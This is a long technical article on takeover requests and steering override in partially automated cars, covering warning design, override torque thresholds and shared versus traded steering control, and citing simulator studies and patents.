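Every driver experienced four versions of the request. One used vibration alone, and the other three added augmented reality graphics that appeared to lie on the road. A blue sphere marked the slow vehicle. A "carpet" showed a green strip along the left lane if it was free, or a red barrier on the lane line if it was not. An arrow showed the driver what to do, pointing left in green for a lane change or backwards in red for braking.

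| | Vibration alone | Sphere on the hazard | Carpet | Arrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left lane free: changed lane in time | 96.0% | 86.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Left lane free: braked needlessly | 12.0% | 33.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| Left lane free: median time to change lane | 6.97 s | 6.65 s | 5.54 s | 5.54 s |
| Left lane occupied: waited for the cars to pass | 77.3% | 78.7% | 85.3% | 84.0% |

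The graphics did not make drivers start responding any sooner. With every version, drivers looked up after about 1.5 s and put a hand on the wheel after about 2 s. They already had the answers to the first two questions from the seat, so the graphics could only affect what they did next. Measuring only the time until drivers put a hand on the wheel would have shown no benefit from the graphics.

With the carpet or arrow, drivers changed lanes about 1.4 s sooner than with vibration alone when the lane was free, and fewer of them pulled out in front of the approaching cars when it was not. The second improvement was only five or six takeovers out of 75. The sphere showed drivers where the problem was but not what to do about it, and they braked needlessly in 25 takeovers out of 75, against 9 with vibration alone. Part of that difference could be due to the order of the takeovers, because the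 sphere trial presented the two kinds in a different order from the vibration trial. The arrow trial used the same order as the vibration trial, so the comparison between those two is cleaner.

An earlier experiment in Kim and colleagues' review supports the same conclusion. Lorenz, Kerschbaum and Schumann (2014) marked either the dangerous area in red or a recommended path around it in green. A quarter of the drivers who saw red braked to a stop without changing lane, while all of those who saw green followed similar paths around the obstacle. Drivers apparently treat a marked hazard as a reason to brake and a marked path as a reason to steer. If stopping is the safe response, marking the hazard may be better.

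Advice of this kind can also be dangerous. When the left lane was occupied, drivers with the arrow turned their heads less about 70 m after the request than drivers without it. They may have had less need to check the lane, or, as Eriksson and colleagues suggest, they may have fixed on the graphic and neglected the rest of the scene, which is called attentional tunnelling. The graphics in the study were always correct, but a system that has just reached its limits may give wrong advice, and a driver who has learned to trust a green arrow could follow it into another car. Drivers also did not always follow correct advice, and made an unsafe lane change in about 15% of cases even with a red barrier shown on the lane line.

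Vibration and light can also convey direction. Mineta Transportation Institute (2022) reports that vibration patterns in places such as the seat, belt and steering wheel can convey the location, urgency and direction of moving objects during a takeover. However, designers use direction in two opposite ways. In one experiment reviewed by Kim and colleagues, the seat vibrated on the side the driver should move towards, and drivers steered sooner and chose the correct direction more often. In another, the vibration showed where another vehicle was approaching from, and drivers changed lane sooner and checked their mirrors more.

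Both designs worked for drivers who knew what the signals meant. Someone who changes cars could read "car on your left" as "go left". A buzz on the left as the car drifts left is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the line is close or that the driver should steer left, and a driver who steers left will cross the line. A convention shared by manufacturers would help, as would graphics that appear on the road itself, which leave less to interpret. Torque through the steering wheel can convey the direction physically, but it is continuous guidance rather than a warning.

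### Saying how soon, and why

Designers can signal urgency through loudness, faster pulses or words. Kim and colleagues give "Danger! Collision Imminent, You have control!" as an example of a very urgent spoken alert and "Notice! Toll ahead, Want to take over?" as an example of a mild one. In an experiment with time budgets of 3 s and 7 s, the more urgent request shortened takeover time only when drivers had 7 s. With 3 s, drivers could presumably already see from the road that the situation was urgent.

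Urgent signals can also do harm. Politis, Brewster and Pollick (2015) varied the wording and vibration of requests by urgency. Takeover times fell, but drivers sometimes failed to take back control, and lane deviation afterward increased. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which drivers responded rapidly to urgent cues on straight roads, but on curves responded more slowly to urgent cues than to non-urgent ones. The slower response matters for steering errors because a car that stops steering leaves its lane sooner on a curve.

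The usual compromise is to escalate the warning. The car starts with a mild signal and adds sound, vibration or stronger wording if the driver does not respond, so an attentive driver never hears the alarm. This works only if there is time for the mild stage. If the car will cross the lane line in 2.7 s, as in the earlier example, a 2 s first stage leaves only 0.7 s for the stronger signal that gets a distracted driver's attention. Some urgent errors therefore need the strongest signal at once.

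Gomaa and colleagues studied whether takeover requests should adapt to the driver and the road. In their first simulator experiment, 37 drivers received requests 4, 8 or 12 s before the automation switched off. In the second, 29 drivers received a request 7 s before a collision, either in their line of sight or on a tablet 30 cm to the right of the wheel. In both experiments, drivers did another task and pressed a button to take over. Based on the results, the researchers suggest giving drivers more time and a head-up display for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings, and less time and a lower display for hazardous takeovers in simple surroundings.

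The experiments support these rules only loosely. Gomaa and colleagues varied the time budget only in takeovers without a hazard, so the case for shorter budgets in hazardous events is an extrapolation. "Complex" describes the city in the first experiment, with its traffic and visual clutter, but the countryside in the second, where speeds were higher. The drivers experienced preset warnings, and the adaptive strategies came from the later analysis. Adapting to the driver is still sensible, because a person looking down at a phone and a person watching the road need different things from a warning. But drivers also learn what a warning means by meeting it repeatedly, and we don't yet know whether a car that changes its warnings is clearer than one that always behaves the same way.

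Explaining the reason for a takeover request has produced mixed results. In Forster and colleagues' 2017 experiment, 17 drivers read a magazine until a beep sounded, with or without a spoken explanation. With the explanation, they looked up no sooner but put their hands on the wheel sooner and rated the request as more useful. In another experiment, adding a symbol of hands holding the wheel to a sound raised takeover time from 4.32 to 4.88 s. Drivers can listen to speech while looking at the road, but a symbol on a display draws their eyes away from it. In a third experiment, a message telling drivers to check for hazards did not change takeover time but made them use their mirrors.

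### Overload, false alarms and startle

Most of the more elaborate interfaces in Kim and colleagues' review helped or did no measurable harm. Of 27 comparisons of takeover time, 17 showed a significant reduction and three a significant increase. Two of the increases occurred when designers added text or an icon to a sound, and the third when they added augmented reality to vibration. Kim and colleagues suggest information overload as the cause, and a driver with 3 s left has little time to read.

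However, a slower response is not always worse, because drivers may be using the time to understand the scene. Sekadakis compared a basic interface with one that combined visual, auditory and haptic cues and adapted its feedback to the driver. With the richer interface, drivers became aware of the request sooner, took longer over the transition and had fewer close encounters with other vehicles. They were also less distracted, so some of the improvement may have come from what the interface did before the request. If the time budget allows, a warning that drivers notice sooner but act on more slowly may be a good one.

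In the 51 studies that Sekadakis and Yannis pooled, by contrast, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, more variation in lane position and a moderate increase in crash rates. Urgency may explain both the faster takeovers and the worse driving, so this is weak evidence that hurrying drivers causes them to crash.

Startle could contribute to these poor responses. A sudden loud alarm may make a driver jerk the wheel before looking at the road. The experiments on urgency are consistent with this but do not show that startle is the cause, since stronger wording might also mislead drivers or make them rush deliberately. An alarm that starts more softly would be a reasonable precaution where the time budget permits. Weakening the alarm for everyone would be a mistake, given how the slowest drivers fared with only a flashing symbol in the experiment by Naujoks and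 colleagues.

False alarms make warnings less clear, but settings that reduce them can also miss more real errors. In a hypothetical example, the automation makes five errors that require the driver to intervene over 10,000 km. With sensitive settings, the car warns of four of them but also issues 50 false warnings, so only about one warning in 14 is real. With stricter settings, it issues only five false warnings but warns of three errors, so three warnings in eight are real and the driver gets no warning of the other two errors.

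Naujoks and colleagues expect frequent false alarms to make takeover requests less effective and drivers less willing to use the automation. They add that the urgent signals that work best in a real emergency are likely to be the most annoying when there is none. Liang and colleagues note that very early requests carry the same risk. One remedy is to keep the strongest alarm for near-certain problems and use a quieter signal for doubtful ones. Another is to state the reason for the request, so that a driver who hears "lane markings unclear" can look at the road and see that the warning was accurate, even if the driver didn't need to take over.

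An owner may drive for weeks between real takeover requests and get several false ones in the meantime. The owner can then notice a warning and still not believe that it calls for action. Short experiments provide little evidence about this problem. Eriksson and colleagues, for example, gave drivers a takeover request about every 110 s, and every request was genuine.

### Errors the car does not detect

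All of these designs depend on the car detecting a problem. In a silent failure, such as the earlier case where the car mistook a repair seam for a lane line, the chime, vibration and arrow never start, so making them clearer doesn't help.

Displays that show how well the automation is working may help drivers prepare before any takeover request, because drivers can watch more closely when it is working poorly. In three experiments reviewed by Kim and colleagues, drivers with such displays took over sooner, and the difference was significant in two. One experiment used a seven-level scale during snow or fog. Drivers trusted the automation less with the display than without it, which was appropriate in those conditions. The car can also bring the driver's attention back to the road at intervals. When it interrupted a film every 30 s to show the road ahead, drivers took over faster and knew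 more about the situation around them.

Confidence displays work for errors that come with uncertainty, such as those caused by a snow-covered camera or faded paint, but not when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result. If the software mistook a pavement seam for a lane line and followed it toward the next lane, the display would show high confidence, and a driver who had learned to rely on it would have less reason to look up.

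## The force needed to override automated steering

When the automation steers wrongly without warning, the driver's main way to correct it is to turn the steering wheel, which the motor may be turning the other way. Software settings, which differ between cars, determine how much force the driver needs and how the car responds.

### How the motor holds the wheel

In electric power steering, a motor on the steering column or rack helps turn the front wheels. A torque sensor, usually a torsion bar, sits between the steering wheel and the motor. The bar is a thin steel rod that twists slightly when the driver turns one end and the rest of the steering resists at the other. In manual driving, the software reads the twist and adds motor torque in the same direction, so the driver supplies only a small part of the effort.

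Lane centering uses the same motor to hold a steering angle. The software works out a path along the lane and the angle needed to follow it. A sensor measures the actual angle, and a controller sets the motor torque to reduce the difference. This cycle repeats many times a second.

Automated steering works to reduce the difference between the wheel's actual angle and its target angle, so the motor pushes back when a driver turns the wheel away from the target. *Pairdriver Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving* (Shoji, Nakade and colleagues, 2023), a technical paper from the steering manufacturer JTEKT, explains that angle control rejects manual input as a disturbance. It counters a gust of wind in the same way. The driver feels a spring-like resistance that increases the further the wheel turns from the target. Some controllers also add up the difference over time, so the resistance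 keeps growing even if the driver holds the wheel still at an angle away from the target.

The torque sensor's reading equals the driver's torque only in a steady state, as Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura point out in *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*. The steering wheel has inertia, so the sensor's torsion bar twists when the motor moves the wheel suddenly, even if nobody is touching it. For a wheel with a moment of inertia of 0.04 kg m², going from rest to 100° per second in 0.07 s would produce a reading of about 1 Nm. A pothole can therefore produce a raw signal similar to a driver's input. Fuchs and colleagues instead estimate the driver's torque with a model of the steering.

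### Centering the car or yielding to the driver

Virtually all available steering systems combine power assistance and angle control in the same way, according to Fuchs and colleagues, who call it blended control. In simplified form:

motor torque = power assistance + w × angle-control torque

The weight w sets how much authority the automation has. Suppose that at a weight of 1 the motor resists with 0.5 Nm, felt at the steering wheel, for every degree the wheel is off target. The table shows how far a 0.5 Nm pull from a sloping road would move the wheel, and how hard a driver would have to push to hold it 6° off target. The figures are invented and leave out power assistance and tyre resistance.

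| Weight | Movement caused by the sloping road | Torque to hold the wheel 6° off target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1° | 3 Nm |
| 0.4 | 2.5° | 1.2 Nm |
| 0.1 | 10° | 0.3 Nm |

A high weight keeps the car well centred but makes it hard to steer by hand, and lowering the weight to make steering easier also lets the car wander. No fixed weight solves both problems, because the controller resists the driver's steering with the same stiffness it uses against disturbances from the road.

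Some recent cars use a lower weight, which lets the driver steer along with the automation but keeps the car less tightly centered in its lane. Fuchs and colleagues think the looser centering also has an advantage, because drivers are less likely to trust a car too much when it visibly needs help. They work for JTEKT, which is developing a rival design that doesn't need to switch off when the driver steers, so they have an interest in the shortcomings of blended control. However, the trade-off between shared steering and tight centering follows from the mechanics and doesn't depend on their judgment.

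### Detecting an override

An override strategy avoids the trade-off by changing the weight during the drive, keeping it high while the driver is passive and lowering it when the driver's torque passes a threshold. Shoji and colleagues explain that lane centering typically disengages above such a threshold. If the system steers gently, engineers can set the threshold low, and the driver hardly notices the change. A smooth change is harder when the system steers more firmly.

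The simplest test uses torque alone. For example, in the simulator experiment that Kerschbaum, Lorenz and Bengler describe in *Highly automated driving with a decoupled steering wheel*, any steering torque above 1 Nm shut the automation off.

Lee and Litkouhi (2015), in *System and method for enhanced steering override detection during automated lane centering*, a General Motors patent, combine torque with angle. Their software uses a model of the steering's inertia, damping and stiffness to calculate the torque and angle it should find if the driver is not intervening. It then disengages the automation if either of these differences is too large:

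|measured torque − expected torque| > torque threshold

|measured angle − expected angle| > angle threshold

Other versions use only one test or require both. The torque test can detect a driver pushing hard against a wheel that the motor is holding still, while the angle test can detect one who has moved a lightly held wheel with little effort. The thresholds can also vary with speed and road curvature. Lee and Litkouhi suggest a higher override torque at low speed, because the car takes more effort to steer, and a lower one at high speed, because the driver may need to regain control quickly.

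How long a driver pushes on the wheel helps to distinguish deliberate steering from an accidental bump. *Method and system for intelligent scaling of torque overlay intervention* (2016), a European patent, scales the assistance torque according to how hard the driver is steering. If the driver keeps overriding it for a set period, the torque drops to the lowest level allowed in that situation, then fades out after a further period. A related patent, *Method and system for adaptation of a steering wheel torque overlay*, also multiplies the lane-keeping torque by a factor that depends on the driver's torque, so the driver meets less resistance without switching the system off.

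The threshold can also change during the drive. In *Controller and Method for Generation of Steering Overlay Signal* (2023), it depends on how long the car has been applying steering torque. In *Lane Keeping Assist Method and System*, Kim (2019) adjusts it during a signalled lane change according to the gap between the car's actual and target paths.

These patents describe how a system could work, but not whether cars on the road use it or how well drivers cope with it. Each refinement also has a drawback. If the software waits 0.3 s to confirm that a push is deliberate, a car drifting at 0.3 m/s moves another 9 cm towards the line. A threshold that varies with speed, road and time may suit each situation better but is harder for the driver to learn.

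### Three torques that "override" can refer to

The response torque is the torque at which the car starts to follow the driver. The switch-off torque is the torque at which the automation disengages. The manoeuvre torque is the torque the driver needs to steer around the obstacle or back into the lane, and it depends on the speed, tyres, power assistance and any torque the automation is still applying.

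In the invented car above, suppose the weight is 1 and the automation switches off at 2 Nm. The wheel starts to move at the slightest push, so the response torque is close to zero. The driver has turned the wheel 4° when the automation switches off. If avoiding an obstacle takes 20°, the driver needs only the ordinary manual steering torque for the remaining 16°. If the angle controller had stayed on, the driver would have needed 10 Nm just to overcome it.

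A correction of 3° would take only 1.5 Nm, which is too little to switch off the automation. The driver could hold the car away from the line, but the motor would steer back towards it as soon as the driver eased their effort on the wheel. In a silent failure, a small correction can therefore be harder to complete than a large one.

Some systems suspend the automation without switching it off. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), drivers of a simulated car had full control of the steering when they applied more than 0.2 Nm of torque. Once the torque had stayed below that level for a second, the automation gradually resumed steering. This is convenient after steering around a pothole. But if the software has missed a motorcyclist, as it did in the experiment, and the driver swerves clear but relaxes too early, the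 car could steer towards the motorcyclist again.

Some sources give steering effort as a force at the rim and others as a torque, which is the force multiplied by the wheel's radius. UNECE limits the force needed to override an emergency steering function to 50 N, or 9.5 Nm at a radius of 0.19 m. According to *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, by Deylen, Terrell and colleagues, the Australasian rating programme ANCAP uses a limit of 3.5 Nm for lane support. In *A Study on Shared Steering Control in Driving Experience Perspective*, Park, Han and Lee (2018) cite two earlier works in which drivers had trouble overriding lane-keeping torque above 3 Nm.

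| Value | Torque | Force at the rim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation yields in George and colleagues' simulator | 0.2 Nm | 1.1 N |
| Automation shuts off in Kerschbaum and colleagues' simulator | 1 Nm | 5.3 N |
| Lane-keeping torque above which drivers struggled, as cited by Park and colleagues | 3 Nm | 15.8 N |
| ANCAP limit for overriding lane support | 3.5 Nm | 18.4 N |
| UN limit for overriding an emergency steering function | 9.5 Nm | 50 N |

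One newton is roughly the weight of a small apple, and 50 N is the weight of about 5 kg. The values span a factor of nearly 50. The two simulator values are switching thresholds, while the ANCAP and UN values are upper limits on the force needed, so a car that meets them may yield at a much lower force. The force also depends on where the driver holds the wheel. Someone pushing on a spoke 0.1 m from the centre needs 35 N to produce 3.5 Nm.

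### Too much resistance and too little

Too much resistance delays a correction. Suppose a driver's torque builds up at 10 Nm per second and the car doesn't respond until the torque reaches the threshold. The driver reaches a 1 Nm threshold in 0.1 s, a 3.5 Nm threshold in 0.35 s and a 9.5 Nm threshold in 0.95 s. In the earlier example, where the car starts 0.8 m from the line and drifts at 0.3 m/s, it moves 3 cm, 11 cm and 29 cm in those times. A car that is steering out of its lane more sharply moves farther.

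Those delays assume that the driver keeps pushing harder. A hesitant driver, or one with a single hand on the wheel, may stop at 3 Nm and never pass a 3.5 Nm threshold. Fuchs and colleagues also warn that too much resistance at the start of a lane change may lead the driver to think the system has refused it. A driver who feels the wheel pushing back during a steering error might likewise think the car is avoiding something and let it steer.

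*Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control* (2024) gives some support to these concerns. In its tests, automatic evasive steering reduced accidents and near misses, but the paper describes the conflict at the wheel as sometimes unsafe and uncomfortable, especially in critical manoeuvres that need high assistance torque. A strong motor that helps when the automation is right can therefore be dangerous when it is wrong. One safeguard is to limit the motor instead of adjusting the threshold. *Method and System for Safe Limiting of Torque Overlay Intervention*, another patent, caps the steering torque and how quickly it can rise, so that the driver has time to take control after a worst-case fault.

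If overriding takes too little force, the driver can end the assistance by accident. A hand resting on the side of the rim with a weight of half a kilogram applies about 0.9 Nm, which is more than four times George and colleagues' threshold and nearly Kerschbaum and colleagues' 1 Nm. The same hand at the top of the wheel applies hardly any torque, so whether the car stays in automated mode may depend on how the driver is sitting.

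Accidental overrides are more likely in cars that detect the driver's hands by torque on the steering wheel, because the driver has to apply enough torque to be detected but not enough to override the automation. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users, some of whom described disengagements they could not explain. The interviews do not establish whether an unintended push on the wheel caused any of them.

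An unnoticed override is most dangerous in a bend, where the driver has to discover it without any pull at the wheel.

### The moment of release

A driver who overcomes the steering motor's resistance is applying more force to the wheel than the manoeuvre requires. When the motor stops resisting, all of that force suddenly turns the car.

Suppose that in manual driving each newton metre at the steering wheel accelerates the car sideways by 1 m/s², and the driver wants a gentle correction of 1 m/s². If the automation switches off abruptly at 2 Nm, the car accelerates sideways at 2 m/s² until the driver's arms relax. If that takes 0.2 s, the car then moves sideways 0.2 m/s faster than the driver intended. With a switch-off torque of 3.5 Nm, the excess is 0.5 m/s, enough to cross a 0.8 m gap in 1.6 s unless the driver corrects it. A high switch-off torque can therefore cause both a late correction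 and an overshoot.

Lee and Litkouhi describe a similar problem at high speed. If the threshold is too high, the driver may oversteer to regain control, and late detection then makes the wheel move suddenly or jerk.

The usual remedy is to fade the motor torque out gradually. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) compared an abrupt handover with one that adapted to the driver. One participant's steering input varied about twice as widely with the abrupt handover. In a lane change, it ranged from −2.0 to +1.9 with the abrupt handover and from −0.9 to +0.9 with the adaptive one. In a double lane change, the ranges were −3.2 to +2.1 and −1.8 to +1.0. One participant's results are not enough to estimate the size of the effect for drivers in general. The study also tested a planned handover, which is gentler than overpowering a motor that is steering the wrong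 way.

During a silent failure, the motor keeps steering towards the line while its torque fades, so a fade that feels smooth in an ordinary lane change may be too slow for an urgent correction. The torque could fade faster when the driver pushes harder, but it would then drop most abruptly for the drivers most likely to overshoot.

### What ANCAP measured

ANCAP began its research after drivers complained about lane support systems that intervene near the edge of the lane. Some said the car had "wrenched" the wheel from their hands or they no longer felt in control. Many had switched the system off. Deylen and colleagues analysed 655 tests carried out on 28 vehicles between 2019 and 2024 to find what the unpopular systems had in common.

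Deylen and colleagues measured override effort by having a steering robot hold the car on a path across the lane line while the lane support applied torque to steer it back. The robot's torque showed how much force a driver would need to stay on the intended path. Some cars that had drawn complaints required more than 3.5 Nm. The researchers conclude that override torque is a good indicator of poor acceptance.

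That conclusion is plausible, but the tests do not isolate the effect of torque. The disliked systems typically also turned the wheel further and faster, and they moved the car back across the lane faster. Any of these could have caused the complaints. The robot follows its path regardless of resistance, so the tests also cannot show whether a surprised person would push hard enough.

ANCAP chose the 3.5 Nm limit after benchmarking the European car industry, as a level that drivers could easily override and manufacturers could commonly achieve. The limit does not come from an experiment on how quickly drivers can correct an error. It separates unusually stiff systems from the rest, but it doesn't establish that a system at 3.4 Nm is safe or one at 3.6 Nm is dangerous.

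One car in the tests mistakenly steered in response to construction seams in the tarmac. A driver in that car would have to overcome the full lane-support torque to keep going straight. ANCAP tested lane support that acts briefly near the edge of the lane, so its torque figures may not apply to Level 2 lane centering, which steers continuously.

### Few experiments vary the threshold

Very few published experiments appear to have given drivers the same steering error with different override thresholds and measured how well they corrected it, although this would be the obvious test. Most related work varies the assistance torque, compares complete strategies or asks drivers what they find acceptable.

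Park and colleagues had 18 drivers, aged 23 to 29, drive at about 70 km/h in a simulator with lane-keeping assistance. The assistance applied up to 1, 2 or 3 Nm of torque at a standard predicted deviation, and began to act when the car was predicted to be 0, 0.4 or 0.8 m from the lane centre. The drivers first tried out each setting freely, then typed messages on a phone while driving. They rated disturbance and satisfaction from 0 to 100.

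| Assistance torque | Standard deviation of lane position | Disturbance | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Nm | 0.44 m | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| 2 Nm | 0.36 m | 33.0 | 57.1 |
| 3 Nm | 0.26 m | 50.8 | 50.8 |

The strongest setting kept the car steadiest but disturbed drivers most. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between 2 and 3 Nm, and a regression estimated that it peaked at about 2.3 Nm. Drivers usually felt less torque than these labels suggest, because the full torque applied only when the software predicted that the car would be 2.45 m from the lane centre one second later. At a predicted deviation of 1.1 m, the 3 Nm setting produced only about 1.3 Nm if it acted from the lane centre. Because the assistance steered correctly, the experiment shows how much help drivers like but not how much resistance they can overcome when the assistance is wrong.

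*Driver Steering Override for Lane-Keeping Aid Using Computer-Aided Engineering* (2015) compared Volvo's production override strategy with a concept that adapted the intervention to the driver's steering torque and the road. It presents two test runs with each strategy in real cars and reproduces them in simulation. The choice of strategy affected how much the lane-keeping aid helped, but two runs with each are too few to show which would suit most drivers.

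*Evaluation and Optimization of Driver Steering Override Strategy for LKAS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) linked drivers' questionnaire answers to objective measures of the steering, then used the relationship to find the best-rated strategy. Engineers can use this as a target for tuning, but an override strategy that drivers find acceptable on an uneventful drive may not help them in an emergency.

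Fuchs and colleagues directly varied the initial resistance a driver had to overcome to start an assisted lane change in their test car. They tested low, middle and high settings with just one participant, who put in more effort at higher settings. This confirms that engineers can tune the resistance, but it provides little evidence about the best setting for an urgent correction.

### Disconnecting the steering wheel

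Another way to avoid a torque conflict is to disconnect the steering wheel from the front wheels while the automation drives. Kerschbaum and colleagues tested this with 48 BMW employees in a moving simulator. They compared a steering wheel that was always connected with two that disconnected and stayed still during automated driving. One of these was an ordinary wheel that stayed straight, and the other had no visible spokes to show which way it was turned. Drivers could still override the automation by steering, and the disconnected wheels took 0.2 s to reconnect.

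In a comparison drive, 32 participants tried both the ordinary disconnected wheel and the connected one. Even when told about the difference, 47% did not notice it, mostly because they had not been looking at the wheel. The connected wheel moved by at most 6° on this road, so the difference was small.

In the takeover test, a tone and a red icon signalled drivers to take over partway through a bend around roadworks, while they were travelling at 120 km/h and doing a search task on a tablet. Each driver used only one of the wheels. Because of simulator faults, the measures below cover only 11 to 13 drivers per group.

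| | Connected | Disconnected, ordinary wheel | Disconnected, no visible spokes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to a settled grip | 2.27 s | 1.96 s | 1.47 s |
| Largest steering wheel angle | 13.3° | 12.5° | 10.5° |
| Standard deviation of lane position | 0.21 m | 0.17 m | 0.15 m |

The ordinary disconnected wheel did not differ significantly from the connected one, but the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate harm. The wheel without visible spokes did significantly better on all three measures. Kerschbaum and colleagues suggest that it was easier to grasp because no spokes got in the way of the thumbs, so its shape may explain the improvement better than the disconnection does.

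A disconnected steering wheel no longer points the same way as the front wheels, so it has to be realigned when the driver takes over. Turning it by 6° in 0.2 s means an average speed of 30° per second. In a bend that needs 60°, turning it in the same time would require 300° per second, perhaps while the driver is reaching for the rim. Shoji and colleagues note that a slower reconnection would be more comfortable but could delay the driver's manoeuvre.

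Among the drivers who noticed the disconnected wheel or remembered it when asked, 76% preferred the connected one. They complained that with the wheel disconnected, they could not tell what the automation was doing or detect a failure. This may be acceptable at Level 3, but at Level 2 drivers would no longer feel the pull on the wheel that might reveal a silent failure.

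## Steering together with the automation or taking turns

Once a driver starts to turn the wheel, the steering motor can either keep steering alongside the driver or stop. If it keeps steering, the driver can correct it without losing its help, but must push against it whenever they want to steer differently. If it stops, the driver meets no resistance from the motor but has to realise that the automation is no longer steering.

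### Sharing, trading and cooperative steering

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank distinguished between sharing control, where a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time, and trading control, where they work on it at different times. In **traded control**, either the driver or the automation steers, and authority switches between them.

According to *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), a task can be shared only if either party could do it alone under the right conditions. A lane departure warning doesn't qualify, because the driver still does all the steering. In **haptic shared control**, the driver and the automation both apply torque to a steering wheel that stays mechanically linked to the front wheels, so the steering wheel's movement reflects both inputs. Control can be shared for one task and traded for another.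 For example, a driver using haptic steering guidance and adaptive cruise control shares the steering with the automation and trades speed control.

For a product to count as having **cooperative steering**, lane centering must at least stay on while the driver steers within the lane, according to *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024). This criterion doesn't limit how hard the system can resist the driver, and some systems that meet it push back so hard that drivers complain of the car "fighting" them.

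Suppose a driver moves 30 cm to the left within the lane to give a lorry more room. The designs differ in what the motor does during and after this manoeuvre.

| Design | While the driver steers | When the driver relaxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haptic shared control, including cooperative lane centering | The motor keeps pushing towards its own target | The motor brings the car back to the target |
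| Traded control with automatic return | The motor's steering torque drops to zero | The motor resumes after a delay |
| Traded control with manual return | The motor's steering torque drops to zero | Nobody steers until the driver steers again or restarts the system |

### How stiffness divides the authority

The motor's spring-like pull towards the automation's target angle has a counterpart in the driver's arms, which pull towards the angle the driver wants. The driver can stiffen this second spring by tensing the muscles. If θ is the actual wheel angle, a simple model is:

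motor torque = kₐ × (θₐ − θ)

driver torque = k_d × (θ_d − θ)

Here θₐ and θ_d are the two target angles, and kₐ and k_d are the stiffnesses in newton metres per degree. Leaving out the resistance of the tyres and the steering itself, the wheel comes to rest where the two torques cancel:

θ = (kₐθₐ + k_dθ_d) ÷ (kₐ + k_d)

The wheel settles at an average of the automation's and the driver's target angles, weighted by stiffness (kₐ for the automation, k_d for the driver), so the automation's share of the authority is kₐ ÷ (kₐ + k_d). In this invented example, the automation's target is 0° and the driver's is 10°.

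| Motor stiffness | Driver stiffness | Resulting angle | Torque each applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 Nm/° | 0.3 Nm/° | 5° | 1.5 Nm |
| 0.9 Nm/° | 0.3 Nm/° | 2.5° | 2.25 Nm |
| 0.9 Nm/° | 0.9 Nm/° | 5° | 4.5 Nm |

Tripling the motor's stiffness (kₐ) halves the driver's effect on the car. A driver who tenses up to match it gets the original angle back but has to apply three times the torque. *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, 2018) found the same pattern in a simulated steering wheel with a virtual driver. As the motor's stiffness approaches infinity, the driver can no longer override it. In traded control, kₐ falls to zero once the driver's torque passes the threshold, and the driver gets the full 10°.

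Real controllers usually add a torque that steers along the planned path even when driver and automation agree. Zwaan set it to 80% of the steering needed, so the driver had to supply the rest and stayed involved.

### The case for sharing

De Winter and his co-authors wrote their paper as a debate. Abbink, who argues for sharing control, attributes the well-known problems of supervising automation to trading control. Drivers who only watch lose track of the road and of what the system is doing, and then have to act at the worst moment. With haptic guidance, they keep their hands on the wheel and feel where the automation is steering, so they can resist a wrong movement by reflex while it is still small. They also keep the assistance when they correct it, so they have less reason to put up with a poor lane position.

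Abbink's most striking evidence is a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while everyone who had been supervising the automation drove off the road. De Winter replies that a complete sensor failure right before a bend is very rare. That rarity limits how often shared control would help, but a driver still needs protection when such a failure happens.

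In ordinary driving, the benefits are small. In one simulator study that de Winter cites, drivers on a narrow road strayed 7.4 cm from the lane centre on average with haptic guidance and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113.3 km/h compared with 105.7 km/h, which could offset some of the safety gain. Petermeijer, the third participant in the debate, adds that little evidence shows that holding the wheel keeps drivers mentally engaged. After months of use, a driver might keep both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

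### The case for taking turns

When a driver swerves round an obstacle under traded control, the steering resists only until the system switches to manual control, whereas under shared control the motor may keep steering towards a path the driver has rejected. Software could try to predict what the driver intends, but de Winter points out that no prediction is perfect, so some conflicts would remain.

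De Winter also argues that drivers are often less capable than the automation in an emergency. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020) simulated automatic steering that always avoided a pedestrian when it worked as intended. With haptic shared control, drivers still hit the pedestrian in a substantial number of cases, because the manoeuvre also depended on their input. In the traded version, the car disconnected the steering wheel so that drivers could not interfere. From these results, de Winter estimates that if the automation steered correctly in 99% of 1,000 emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the rest, there would be 10 collisions with traded control, 55 with stiff guidance and 228 with gentle guidance.

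A driver with a disconnected wheel can't prevent a collision when the automation is wrong, so all 10 of those cases end in collisions. A silent failure that the driver has to correct is one of those cases. The estimate therefore supports letting automation take over in a brief emergency that it handles well, but it gives little support for disconnecting the wheel in a Level 2 system, which depends on the driver to catch its errors.

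Another argument for switching lane centering off when the driver steers concerns mode confusion. If it stays on, the driver may believe that it is off, and the car may then steer before the driver is ready. The driver can't always tell by feel whether it is on. De Winter notes that the guidance torque can be too faint to notice when the car is close to its target path or the driver's grip is light. Switching off gives a simpler rule, because steering always puts the driver in sole charge. But the driver could then make the opposite mistake of steering, assuming that lane centering is still on, and letting go.

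Petermeijer and colleagues (2022) compared traded and shared control on a test track, using the same control algorithm for both. The car's path took it uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over and had to continue manually, while those with shared control steered further away against a counter-torque and kept the assistance. Drivers preferred shared control, though Petermeijer expects both experiences to annoy drivers.

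He proposes choosing between shared and traded control according to the surroundings. Where the road is simple and the car can give long warnings, the driver and the automation can safely take turns. Where the automation's limits are hard to define and errors leave little time, the driver should already be steering. Nobody has tested this hypothesis across the full range of roads. Abbink accepts traded control once carmakers take responsibility for the automation while it is active, so the dispute is mainly about Level 2, where the driver remains responsible.

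### The Delft experiment on silent failures

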